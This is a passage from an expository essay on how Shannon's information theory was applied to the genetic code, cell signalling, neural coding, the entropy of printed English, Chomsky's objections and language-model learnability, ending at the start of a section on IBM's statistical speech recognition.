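The real code is very good by this measure, but not the best possible. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign twenty amino acids to twenty groups, so if one in a million is better, there are trillions of better codes. The comparison also doesn't show how the code became so tolerant. Natural selection may have favoured codes that limited damage, or new amino acids may have taken over triplets that had coded for chemically similar ones as the code grew, which would have produced some tolerance as a by-product.

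Mutual information cannot measure this advantage because, like the entropy that Luce criticized in psychology, it stays the same when labels are swapped. For the same triplet frequencies and reading errors, every code in Freeland and Hurst's comparison has the same mutual information between triplets and amino acids. To distinguish the codes, Freeland and Hurst needed a score for the harm of each substitution, which corresponds to Shannon's function ρ, and they had to take it from chemistry.

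### Was "information" only a metaphor?

In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (1995), the historian Lily Kay argued that biologists did not need the language of information to understand heredity. They had taken it from cybernetics, computing and military communications in the 1940s, when many still thought genes were made of protein. In her view, the language lasted because it gave molecular biology a place in postwar culture, and "not because it worked in the narrow epistemic sense (it did not)". Her 2000 book of the same title extended the argument to the genetic code, which she held was not technically a code.

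Quastler's project supports Kay's account. A library record of his *Essays* shows that the armed forces funded the laboratory that sponsored the volume, and Kay found that his program never produced an agenda for experiments. Golomb rejected her history in his review, but he agreed that no theorem or formula of Shannon's or Wiener's had played any role in molecular biology, and he credited the progress to better biochemical techniques. He objected to the idea that military or computing culture had shaped the research itself, and to Kay's strict use of the word "code". He pointed out that people say Champollion deciphered hieroglyphs, although the scribes had not been trying to hide anything.

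Stegmann defended the word on other grounds. He read the letters, notes and papers of Crick, Gamow and their colleagues from 1953 to 1958 and found that "code" referred to definite proposals about molecules, such as whether triplets overlap. The word also implied that one sequence could generate another, which neutral words like "scheme" did not. The proposals were all false, but they were possible and testable explanations of how proteins form.

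Crick's use of "information" is the best answer to Kay. In a 1957 lecture, published as *On Protein Synthesis*, he defined it as the specification of a protein's amino acid sequence. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, gives the general form as the determination of a sequence of units. This is a claim about causes and doesn't require probabilities. Crick described an experiment that tests it, in which Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat combined the RNA of one strain of tobacco mosaic virus with the protein of another and infected a plant. The new viruses closely resembled the strain that had supplied the RNA, and their protein lacked the amino acid histidine if that strain's protein did.

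The definition also gave a specific meaning to what Crick called the central dogma, that sequence information cannot get out of a protein once it has got in. In 1970 biologists discovered that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, and *Nature* announced that the dogma had been reversed. Crick replied in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* (1970) that he had excluded only transfers from protein to protein or from protein to nucleic acid. A cell that used a protein's sequence to specify a DNA sequence would refute him, but Cobb reports no evidence that this happens in any organism.

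Kay was therefore largely right about Shannon's theory, which did not help to solve the code. But her conclusion does not extend to Crick's concept, which shared only a name with Shannon's. The philosophers Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge, whom Maynard Smith quotes, went further and argued that probability has no place here because the transfer is nearly noiseless. This is a fair objection to basing an account of how cells read triplets on Shannon capacity. It is weaker for a cell responding to a few drifting signal molecules, where the noise is large enough for biologists to measure a capacity in bits.

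## Measuring how much information cells and neurons carry

Shannon's theorems did not help to solve the genetic code, but biologists later used his formulas to calculate figures that experiments could test. An early success concerned how proteins find their binding sites on DNA. A repressor switches off a gene by attaching to a short stretch of DNA beside it, which it must pick out from millions of others. In *Information Content of Binding Sites on Nucleotide Sequences*, Schneider, Stormo and colleagues (1986) calculated in two independent ways how much information this takes.

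### Finding a site in a genome

The first calculation ignores what the sites look like. If a molecule could bind at G places in a genome and γ of them are true sites, finding a site reduces the uncertainty from log₂ G to log₂ γ. The information needed is therefore

R(needed) = log₂(G/γ)

The second calculation uses only the sequences of known sites. The researcher lines them up and counts how often each base occurs at each position. Where all four bases are equally common, the entropy is 2 bits, and where the same base always appears, it is zero. The information at a position is the entropy of the whole genome, which is almost exactly 2 bits per base in *E. coli*, minus the entropy at that position. Adding up these differences gives the information found in the sites.

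Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, have to find the places on RNA where a protein's instructions begin. Schneider and colleagues took *E. coli* to have 3.9 million possible starting places and 2,574 true ones, so picking out a true one requires log₂(3,900,000 ÷ 2,574), or 10.6 bits. They lined up 149 known sites and found that the first base of the start signal was A in 94% of cases, G in 5% and U in 1%. These frequencies give an entropy of 0.37 bits. The maximum for four bases is 2 bits, so this position contributes about 1.6 bits. All the positions together contained 11.0 bits.

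| Molecule that binds | Bits needed | Bits found |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| LexA repressor | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| TrpR repressor | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Lac repressor | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| ArgR repressor | 18.4 | 16.4 |
| Two repressors of the virus lambda | 19.3 | 17.1 |
| RNA polymerase of the virus T7 | 16.5 | 35.4 |

The two columns do not have to agree mathematically. Schneider and colleagues attributed the match to mutation. If sites are more uniform than necessary, harmless mutations accumulate in them until any further loss of uniformity would disrupt the cell's control of its genes. The agreement is loose for individual repressors, since a gap of three bits means a factor of eight in the number of places, and some estimates are based on very few sequences.

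The T7 sites contain about twice the information needed to locate them. Schneider and colleagues proposed that a second protein binds there, and they found a symmetrical pattern in the sites that holds 16.4 bits, nearly half the total. The measurement gave biochemists a hypothesis to test, as Shannon had asked.

But a site can contain the required number of bits and still be hard to find. A pattern of R bits turns up about once in every 2^R positions of a random sequence. If R is exactly log₂(G/γ), the expected number of accidental matches is γ, so a protein guided by the pattern alone would find about as many false sites as true ones. Schneider and colleagues suggested that cells might hide the false ones, for instance by folding the RNA, or that genomes might contain fewer of them than chance predicts. In *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification*,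 Erill and O'Neill (2009) searched real bacterial genomes and concluded that sequence information is often inadequate without other cues, such as the curvature of the DNA. They also argued that the information in a site reflects how tightly the protein has to bind as well as how hard the site is to find, which would mean that the match between the columns has more than one cause.

### Matching a neuron to its surroundings

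Neuroscientists had begun earlier, in 1952, when Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch calculated a limit on the information that one neuron can pass to another. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems have evolved or adapted to represent information efficiently. This idea grew into the efficient coding hypothesis (Tkačik and ten Wolde, 2025, *Information Processing in Biochemical Networks*). Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a nerve that signalled every point separately would use many of its impulses to send what the brain could predict. Barlow suggested that the early stages of vision and hearing remove such redundancy.

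Simon Laughlin tested a version of the hypothesis in 1981 on a type of neuron in the blowfly's eye that responds to contrast with a graded change in voltage. The voltage has a limited range and noise blurs nearby values, so the cell has only a finite number of distinguishable responses. If the noise is equally large throughout the range, the mutual information is greatest when the cell uses all its responses equally often. With ten distinguishable levels, for example, each should cover a tenth of the contrasts that the fly encounters. The response to a given contrast should then be the same fraction of the full range as the proportion of natural contrasts below it. A plot of response against contrast should therefore be steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare.

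Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes and separately recorded the neuron's responses. The curve he predicted from the scenes alone, with no free parameters to adjust, closely matched the recorded responses. The result supports efficient coding in one kind of cell, assuming even noise, but doesn't establish it for the whole brain. Barlow wrote in 2001 that he had put too much emphasis on compression, though he still thought redundancy was important to how the brain works.

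A similar test succeeded for a gene in the fruit fly embryo. The mother deposits RNA for a protein called Bicoid at one end of the egg, so the protein is most concentrated there. Bicoid controls how much of a second protein, Hunchback, each nucleus makes. Biologists can measure how often each concentration of Bicoid occurs in real embryos, which is rarely possible for the inputs of other cells. Tkačik and ten Wolde report that Hunchback levels carry 1.5 bits of information about Bicoid levels, and that the channel from Bicoid to Hunchback has a capacity of 1.7 bits. The measured distribution of Hunchback levels also matched the one that would maximize this information, again without adjustable parameters.

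### One bit through a signalling pathway

In most cells the natural inputs are unknown, so researchers calculate the capacity instead. Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) did this for a pathway in mouse cells in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*. The pathway's input is tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that signals inflammation, and its output is the amount of NF-κB, a protein that moves into the nucleus and switches on genes. They exposed cells to various concentrations of TNF and measured NF-κB in thousands of single nuclei after 30 minutes, when the response peaks. From the spread of responses at each concentration, which describes the noise, they calculated the largest mutual information that any mix of concentrations could produce.

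The result was 0.92 bits, the same as the capacity per digit of Shannon's line that flips one digit in a hundred. That is about enough to tell whether TNF is present, but not how much.

A cell might do better by combining several outputs. If n outputs carry the same signal with independent noise, and both signal and noise follow bell curves, the total is

I = ½ log₂(1 + n × signal variance ÷ noise variance)

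Two outputs of one bit each then give 1.4 bits together, less than two because they partly repeat each other. TNF also activates the protein ATF-2, which carried 0.85 bits. With independent noise, the two proteins should have carried 1.27 bits together, but Cheong and colleagues measured only 1.05. A model in which both pathways share a noisy first stage predicted 1.03. Cheong and colleagues estimated the capacity of this shared stage, the receptors on the cell's surface, at 1.26 bits. By the data-processing inequality, adding pathways after the receptors cannot raise the total above that.

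Neighbouring cells have separate receptors, so their errors are more independent. The average response of 14 cells carried up to 1.8 bits. A more recent model of immune cells, *Modeling heterogeneous signaling dynamics of macrophages* (2025), also places the main sources of noise at the receptors. Individual cells in the model confuse different stimuli, which suggests that a small group could distinguish stimuli that a single cell cannot.

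### What the estimate depends on

Cheong and colleagues took one snapshot of each cell. In *Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks*, Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues (2014) filmed signaling in more than 900,000 living cells across three pathways, including NF-κB. Measurements from any single moment gave less than one bit of information, while whole time courses gave around 1.5 bits.

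The gain comes from separating random, moment-to-moment noise from noise caused by lasting differences between cells, such as the amount of a particular enzyme. In a single reading, a sensitive cell given a low dose can look just like an insensitive cell given a high one. Selimkhanov and colleagues compared two doses in a computer simulation, varying one enzyme by up to 20%. The responses overlapped considerably at both 9 and 24 minutes, but the two readings together separated the doses completely.

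Another way to remove the differences between cells is to test the same cell repeatedly. Keshelava and colleagues (2018), in *High capacity in G protein-coupled receptor signaling*, did so and found a capacity above 2 bits. If S is the state of the cell and the dose X does not depend on it, then

I(X;Y|S) ≥ I(X;Y)

so anyone who knows the state learns at least as much from the response Y as someone who doesn't. An experimenter who pools thousands of cells doesn't know the state of each, but the genes in a cell always respond within that same cell. Whether its peculiarities count as noise therefore depends on whether its own machinery can allow for them.

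The result also depends on whether information is measured per response or over time. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), in *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, sent random trains of light pulses to cells with a light-sensitive receptor and measured a rate of at least 6 bits an hour. A cell that distinguishes little more than "on" from "off" can still transmit a lot if the signal keeps changing. A static measurement would miss the information *E. coli* uses to swim towards food. The bacterium's signalling returns to the same level at any constant concentration, so the mutual information between steady concentrations and steady responses is zero. But it does respond to changes, and Tkačik and ten Wolde give an information rate of about 0.01 bits a second in weak gradients. A model built from the known chemical reactions produced a matching rate.

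*Application of information theory in systems biology* (Uda, 2020) explains that the number of samples needed to estimate a distribution grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each cell's recording. Estimates made with a histogram also vary with the bin width, a problem that recurs when researchers estimate mutual information inside artificial neural networks. One remedy is to reduce each recording to a few features or to a guess at the input. By the data-processing inequality, the reduced recording cannot carry more information about the input than the full one, so its information is a lower bound if there are enough data to estimate it well.

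Even a correct total for the information a cell carries doesn't show which signals the cell can tell apart. In *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses*, Jetka, Nienałtowski and colleagues (2019) calculated how often cells could tell apart each pair of TNF doses. Following NF-κB over time strongly improved discrimination only for high doses.

### Channels without a code

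Shannon's guarantee of rare errors depends on long blocks and a shared code. A cell that meets a dose of TNF has no such code and may have to act on that one dose. Ito and Sagawa (2015), in *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop*, objected that without explicit channel coding inside cells, the achievable rate in Shannon's theorem cannot be properly defined. Hansen and O'Shea (2015), in *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation*, described a gene's control region as effectively a "single-use" channel, whose capacity is measured in bits rather than bits per second. They also pointed out that one bit doesn't guarantee that a cell can tell two signals apart without error, because the same bit could come from several signals that the cell sometimes confuses with one another.

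One reply is that evolution may have found codes of its own. *Generalizing the isothermal efficiency by using Gaussian distributions* (2023) proposes an equivalent of Shannon's theorem for molecules that select among states, under which molecules operating below their capacity may make as few errors as the organism's survival requires. But Shannon's proof that good codes exist does not show that a particular molecule uses one. Tkačik and ten Wolde note that researchers have not studied such codes extensively in biochemical networks.

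The objection defeats only half of the theorem, however. The promise that a system can approach capacity depends on a code, but the limit applies to every system, coded or not. Suppose that a cell meets four doses of TNF equally often, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. If the NF-κB level supplies at most 0.92 bits, at least 1.08 remain. Fano's inequality, named after Robert Fano, converts this remainder into a minimum error rate P:

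h(P) + P log₂ 3 ≥ 1.08

where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P, and the 3 counts the wrong answers. The smallest solution is about 21%. No mechanism that relies on this NF-κB level alone can identify the dose correctly more than about 79% of the time, however cleverly it works.

The calculation needs an upper limit on the information, but many measurements in biology give lower limits, because imperfect instruments add noise and summaries discard detail. The 21% applies to a mechanism that has one snapshot from a cell of unknown state, not to a cell that uses the time course or has other evidence about its own condition.

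Information measures can also appear in theorems that don't require a code. Ito and Sagawa modelled the feedback by which *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration, where one molecule's activity changes a chemical record on the receptor and the record corrects the activity. They used the transfer entropy, which is the mutual information between the present activity and the next state of the record, given the record's present state. From the second law of thermodynamics, they derived a limit on how well the feedback can protect the signal from noise. In a steady state, the transfer entropy sets this limit. In simulations with six kinds of input, the limit was tighter than the one from the ordinary second law.

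None of these limits shows that a cell uses the information its molecules carry. Selimkhanov and colleagues acknowledged that cells may not use all the information in a time course. In yeast, Hansen and O'Shea controlled Msn2, a protein that carries stress signals to genes, and found that the strength of its activation conveyed only 1.2 to 1.3 bits to two natural target genes. This was enough to distinguish no stress from high stress, but gave little information about levels in between.

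The fruit fly embryo provides better evidence that cells use the information they carry. Four genes together carry 4.3 bits about a nucleus's position along the embryo, enough to locate it to within about 1% of the embryo's length. Tkačik and ten Wolde report that researchers converted the activity of these genes into estimates of position and used them to predict later steps in development. The predictions were correct for both mutant and normal embryos, without adjusting any parameters to fit. Shannon had said that only experiments could show whether a person acts like an ideal decoder, and biologists have done that kind of test on the embryo.

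## Predicting printed English, and Chomsky's objection

Shannon ran an experiment on the English language five years before he asked other fields for experiments. He defined the entropy of a language as the limit of a series of approximations, F_N, which fall as N grows. F_N is the uncertainty about a letter for a reader who knows the N − 1 letters before it. For F₁, the reader knows only how common each letter is, and for F₂, the reader also knows the previous letter.

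Frequency tables gave Shannon 4.14 bits for F₁, 3.56 for F₂ and 3.3 for F₃, compared with 4.70 for 26 equally likely letters. The tables stopped at three letters, and counting could not go much further because there are more than 100 trillion possible ten-letter strings. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people instead, because anyone who speaks a language has a vast implicit knowledge of its statistics.

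### From guesses to bits

The experiment used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. A person guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage and kept guessing until they got it right. The experimenter wrote down the number of guesses, and the person went on to the next letter with the correct text so far in view. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses. The passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The first R of "reverse" took fifteen guesses and the V took seventeen, but the three letters after the V took one each.

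The list of numbers contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses in the same order. Given the number 5, the twin takes the fifth guess as the correct letter, and repeating this for each number recovers the whole text. The numbers are therefore a reversible code for English, with much simpler statistics because most of them are 1.

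Let q_i be the proportion of letters that took i guesses. The entropy per letter then lies between two bounds:

Σ i (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

For example, suppose a perfect guesser needs one guess for 80% of letters and two for the rest. If every letter were an 80–20 choice between two options, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter, which is the upper bound. But the guesser would need the same number of guesses if 60% of the letters were certain and 40% were an even choice between two, because it would get half of the even choices right the first time. The entropy would then be 0.40 bits per letter, which is the lower bound.

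For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the guesser consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a further test, the guesser saw about 100 letters of preceding text. Shannon calculated the guesses for the first two rows below directly from frequency tables.

| Preceding letters known | First guess right | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
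|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| about 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter and is roughly 75% redundant.

The upper bound is more secure than the lower bound. It holds for any guesser whose guesses can be repeated exactly. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and used rough calculations to argue that human mistakes did not push it too high. The samples were also small, and the lower bound rises between 9 and 14 letters of context, even though more context cannot make an ideal guesser worse. People generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry, so any estimate of "the entropy of English" applies to a particular kind of text.

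Shannon also had someone guess passages backwards, from end to beginning. This felt much harder, but the first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 when the same passages were guessed forwards. He pointed out that F_N has the same value in both directions, which matters for recent experiments on language models.

### Harris's plan to join grammar and statistics

Shannon's guessers used grammar as well as letter patterns, but the experiment gives only a total. The linguist Zellig Harris wanted a theory that would connect the two. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, calls his proposal probably the best-articulated attempt to marry linguistics with information theory. In the version Harris published in 1988, four constraints shape every sentence:

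- **Partial order:** a word can occur only with words of certain classes. "Sleep" needs a noun, and "chase" needs two.
- **Likelihood:** each word has a roughly stable probability of occurring with each of its possible partners. "Sleep" goes with "children" more often than with "ideas".
- **Reduction:** speakers shorten or drop what is highly likely. "Ann sang and Ann danced" becomes "Ann sang and danced".
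- **Linearization:** speakers have to put the result into a single line of words.

Reduction resembles Shannon's compression because speakers save effort on the parts a listener could predict. Harris also thought that redundancy helps people learn a language. Only a small share of possible sound sequences ever occurs, so a listener can work out where words begin and end.

Harris did not explain how a child could learn stable probabilities from the limited number of sentences it hears, and he said little about how linearization works. His former student Noam Chomsky took up both problems and rejected the statistical part of Harris's plan.

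### Why no finite-state process generates English

Chomsky made his first argument in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, published in September 1956 in the same journal that had printed "The Bandwagon" earlier that year. He argued that no finite-state process can serve as a grammar of English. Such a process has a fixed number of internal states and moves from one to another as it emits each word, so the rest of the sentence depends only on the process's current state. A source in which each word depends on a fixed number of earlier words, like those Shannon used to imitate English, is a finite-state process.

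English pairs "if" with "then" and "either" with "or", as in "If either it rains or it snows, then we stay home", and the inner pair has to close before the outer one. Since a whole sentence can go between the two words of a pair, the pairs can nest to any depth. Ten opening words, each "if" or "either", can form 2^10, or 1,024, sequences, and each sequence requires a different ending. A process with 1,000 states must be in the same state after at least two of these sequences, so it will give some sentences the wrong ending or leave out correct ones. A process with any larger finite number of states fails in the same way at a deeper level of nesting.

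Some long-distance dependencies do not cause this problem. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig gives the example of "She never, ever, ever … fiddles around", where the verb must agree with "she" however many times "ever" is repeated. With enough repetitions, "she" falls outside the range of a chain that looks back a fixed number of words, but a finite-state process can track the agreement with one state for "singular" and another for "plural". Neither can handle nesting in general, because the number of dependencies to track has no limit.

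People lose track after a few levels of nesting, so a large enough finite-state process could cover every sentence anyone will ever say. Chomsky attributed the limit on nesting to speakers' memory, not their grammar. Kornai, in *The counterrevolutionary*, objects that Chomsky stretched this distinction to protect his proof. But even with a limit on depth, a finite-state process has to repeat the pattern for each level, whereas a grammar states it once. Chomsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to use such a process as a theory of grammar. It does not affect Shannon's estimate, because F_N is defined for any source with stable statistics, including one with nested sentences.

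### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky's second argument was aimed at statistics in general. He compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

The first string is grammatical but meaningless, and the second is neither grammatical nor meaningful. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded in 1957 that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English. By 1969 he was calling the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion.

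Pereira tested the claim in 2000 with a model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words. It gives the probability that word y follows word x as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|c)

where the sum runs over 16 hidden classes c. Nobody tells the model what the classes are. A training procedure adjusts the probabilities to fit a body of newspaper text, and words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar classes. If "green" often leads to a class that contains many plural nouns, the model will give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the pair never occurred in the training text. The classes also leave far less to learn. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full table of pairs has 400 million entries, while the class model has about 640,000.

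Pereira's model made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. In Shannon's terms, a code based on the model would record the grammatical sentence in about 18 fewer bits.

Chomsky wrongly assumed that a model must give probability zero to anything it has not seen. This is true only if the model sets each probability equal to the observed frequency, which fits the sample too closely and predicts new text badly. Statisticians avoid the problem by "smoothing", which reserves some probability for unseen events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one such method, published in 1953, before Chomsky made his argument.

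Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so Norvig trained a cruder model, without classes, on books published between 1800 and 1954. Under this model, the grammatical sentence was still about 10,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. Norvig also found that every pair of neighbouring words had occurred before. Kornai found "colorless green" in a mining journal of 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book of 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one of 1932. This weakens Norvig's test a little, because his model had some direct evidence about the pairs. The classes in Pereira's model are better suited to entirely new pairs.

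Pereira claimed only to have met Chomsky's "particular challenge", and much of Chomsky's position still holds. Probability is not the same as grammaticality. Norvig notes that both strings are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well". A long grammatical sentence can also be less probable than a short ungrammatical one, so no single probability cut-off would separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings. Pereira's model is also a finite-state process, so it cannot handle deep nesting, as Chomsky's first argument implies. Other probabilistic models can, such as a probabilistic context-free grammar, which attaches probabilities to rules that can nest.

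Pereira also did not explain how children learn language. The most accurate grammar-learning programs of the time needed a full syntactic analysis of every training sentence, which no child receives. He argued that mathematical results on learning had removed some bad arguments for an inborn grammar, but conceded that the results were too coarse to show how children learn. Engineers needed good predictions more than a theory of grammar, and had used statistical models for speech recognition since the 1970s.

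### Reading times and the limits of memory

In 1959 Chomsky raised another objection to measuring the information in a word. Almost any beginning of a sentence can continue in infinitely many ways, so in his view the next word does not reduce the number of possibilities. Kornai answers that uncertainty depends on how probable the continuations are, not on how many there are. Using a simple statistical model, he calculated 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the word after "Hey have you heard that" and 2.9 bits after "There are many trivial ways".

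Psycholinguists apply the same idea to individual words. The surprisal of a word w is

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)

so a word that had a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Averaged over a text, surprisal is the cross-entropy of the model that supplied the probabilities. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, cite work by John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 for the finding that surprisal correlates with how hard people find a sentence to process. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Levy reported that reading time varies with the logarithm of a word's predictability. On that account, a fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 slows a reader as much as a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000.

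This resembles Hick's idea that people take in information at a constant rate, but his idea failed when the task changed from lamps to vibrating keys. Surprisal improves on the early psychologists' measures by taking context into account. But it requires a model of the reader's expectations, and a correlation between surprisal and reading time doesn't show how the brain uses those expectations.

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, used limits on prediction to explain features of language itself. They started from the observation that people have limited mental resources for predicting what comes next. They then measured how much a predictor must know about the past of a sequence to predict its future as well as possible:

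E = I(past; future) = Σ (F_N − H)

Here H is the entropy that Shannon's series F_N approaches. This "predictive information" is low if a few preceding symbols are enough for good predictions, and high if F_N keeps falling as the context gets longer.

In Futrell and Hahn's simplest simulation, a language encodes the results of three independent weighted coins as strings of three letters, each a or b. There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight strings to the eight outcomes. The languages with the lowest predictive information were exactly those that use one letter for each coin. When two of the coins were strongly correlated, the best language by this measure merged those two into a single unit and kept the third separate. Similarly, "cat" has no separate parts for "furry" and "mammal", because these features go together, but "cats" has a separate ending for number, which varies independently.

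Other simulations favoured languages that keep the letters of a word together and nest phrases inside one another when their parts are correlated. Nesting, which Chomsky had used as an argument against statistical models, can therefore have a statistical explanation.

Futrell and Hahn also compared real languages with altered versions. In all 61 languages they tested, the real words had lower predictive information than words with scrambled sounds. Orders of determiner, numeral, adjective and noun, as in "the three cute cats", were more common across the world's languages when they had lower predictive information, with a correlation of −0.69. The evidence from word endings was weaker for Latin, where more than a tenth of the random reassignments of endings to meanings had lower predictive information than the real one.

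Shannon had asked for tests like these, which could have gone against the hypothesis. They do not show that languages are efficient codes in his sense. The codes that compress messages best usually have no parts that correspond to parts of the meaning. Predictive information is also the same forwards and backwards, so the theory cannot use it to explain why speakers tend to put familiar things first. Many languages allow related words to stand far apart, which seems to raise predictive information. Futrell and Hahn also leave open how languages came to have these properties.

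### Can language models learn impossible languages?

Modern language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, revived the dispute. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that such programs learn languages that humans could learn and languages that they could not "with equal facility". If so, their success would do little to explain why human languages are the way they are.

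Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and some moved the marker for a singular or plural verb four words to the right. They measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 did best on ordinary English, only slightly worse on reversed sentences and those with moved markers, and much worse on shuffled sentences.

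Some of these differences would arise with any model. A random shuffle of ten different words can add up to 22 bits of uncertainty about their order, which no learner can remove. Bowers and Mitchell object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that this language has no structure to learn. But a fixed, reversible rearrangement leaves the entropy of the whole sentence unchanged, so an ideal learner would eventually predict it as well as English. If GPT-2 does worse, the cause is how it learns. Kallini and colleagues suspect that it learns a language more easily when nearby words predict each other. One of their fixed shuffles used a different order for each sentence length, and Bowers and Mitchell reply that any theory would predict that many arbitrary orders are harder to learn than one.

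Full reversal is a poor test for the opposite reason. Shannon noted that F_N is the same in both directions, so even a predictor with a short memory can do equally well on reversed English. A model that learns reversed English easily may still differ from people, but low perplexity alone does not show that it has no human-like preferences.

The finding is also fragile. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences. Ziv and colleagues used different training settings and a different method of dividing text into tokens from Kallini and colleagues. They acknowledge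 that this might explain the disagreement, but they think a real preference should not depend on such choices.

Larger models bring Chomsky's claim closer to the truth for some languages. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much each alteration raised perplexity above that of the matching unaltered text:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
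|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Verb marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | +10% | +7% | +3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to size. But they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen, which had already been trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, so the comparison with GPT-2 doesn't separate the effect of size from that of prior training. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model. The experiment shows that a large model already trained on English can adapt to a strange version of it, but not that it would learn that version equally easily from scratch.

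Futrell and Mahowald argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that critics still treat language models like the word chains of the 1950s. A system that learns from strings of words can form representations of nested structure, just as children learn grammar from sound. They would rather study which languages a model learns easily, and what this shows about its learning biases, than whether it passes a single test.

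It is also uncertain which languages humans cannot learn. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out that raising children with only such a language would be unethical. The main evidence that people could not learn these languages is that nobody speaks them. But a language might also go unspoken because it is hard to use, as Futrell and Hahn's work suggests, even if a child could learn it.

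## From speech recognition to large language models

Frederick Jelinek, whose group at IBM made statistical models of language practical, was an information theorist who had once wanted to be a linguist. As a student at MIT he sat in on Chomsky's lectures and asked about changing fields, but his adviser, Robert Fano, made him finish his doctorate in information theory first. In 1972 he joined IBM's new speech recognition group and soon took charge of it. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that IBM started the group because it worried that customers would stop needing faster computers, and speech recognition was expected to need a lot of computing power.

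Most competing teams relied on stored sound templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl, who also had a doctorate in information theory, treated speech recognition as decoding a message sent through a noisy channel.

### Decoding speech

In IBM's scheme, the speaker chooses a string of words, W. The speaker's voice and the signal-processing equipment together form the channel, which turns W into a string of acoustic symbols, A, with one symbol for each hundredth of a second. The recognizer sees only A and has to work out W. It will get the fewest sentences wrong if it always picks the W with the highest probability given A. Nobody can tabulate these probabilities directly, because almost every recording is new, but Bayes' theorem breaks them into parts that can be estimated:

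P(W|A) = P(A|W) P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer can ignore it and choose the W that maximizes

P(A|W) × P(W)

The first factor is the acoustic model, which gives the probability of the sound if the speaker said W. The second is the language model, which gives the probability that a speaker would say W. Both names come from Jelinek's group.

Suppose that a recording fits two sentences, and that the models give these (invented) probabilities:

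| | "They sell ice cream" | "They sell I scream" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model, P(A\|W) | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Language model, P(W) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Product | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁵² |

The second sentence fits the sound three times better, but the first is 2,000 times more likely as English, so the first is about 670 times more probable overall.

This is the rule of Shannon's ideal decoder, but his coding theorem doesn't imply that it will make few errors here, because nobody designed English for this channel. The rule's accuracy also depends on the two models, both of which IBM had to estimate, and IBM's search through the possible sentences took shortcuts that could miss the best one. IBM could therefore find out whether the method worked only by testing it on real speech.

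### Trigrams and perplexity

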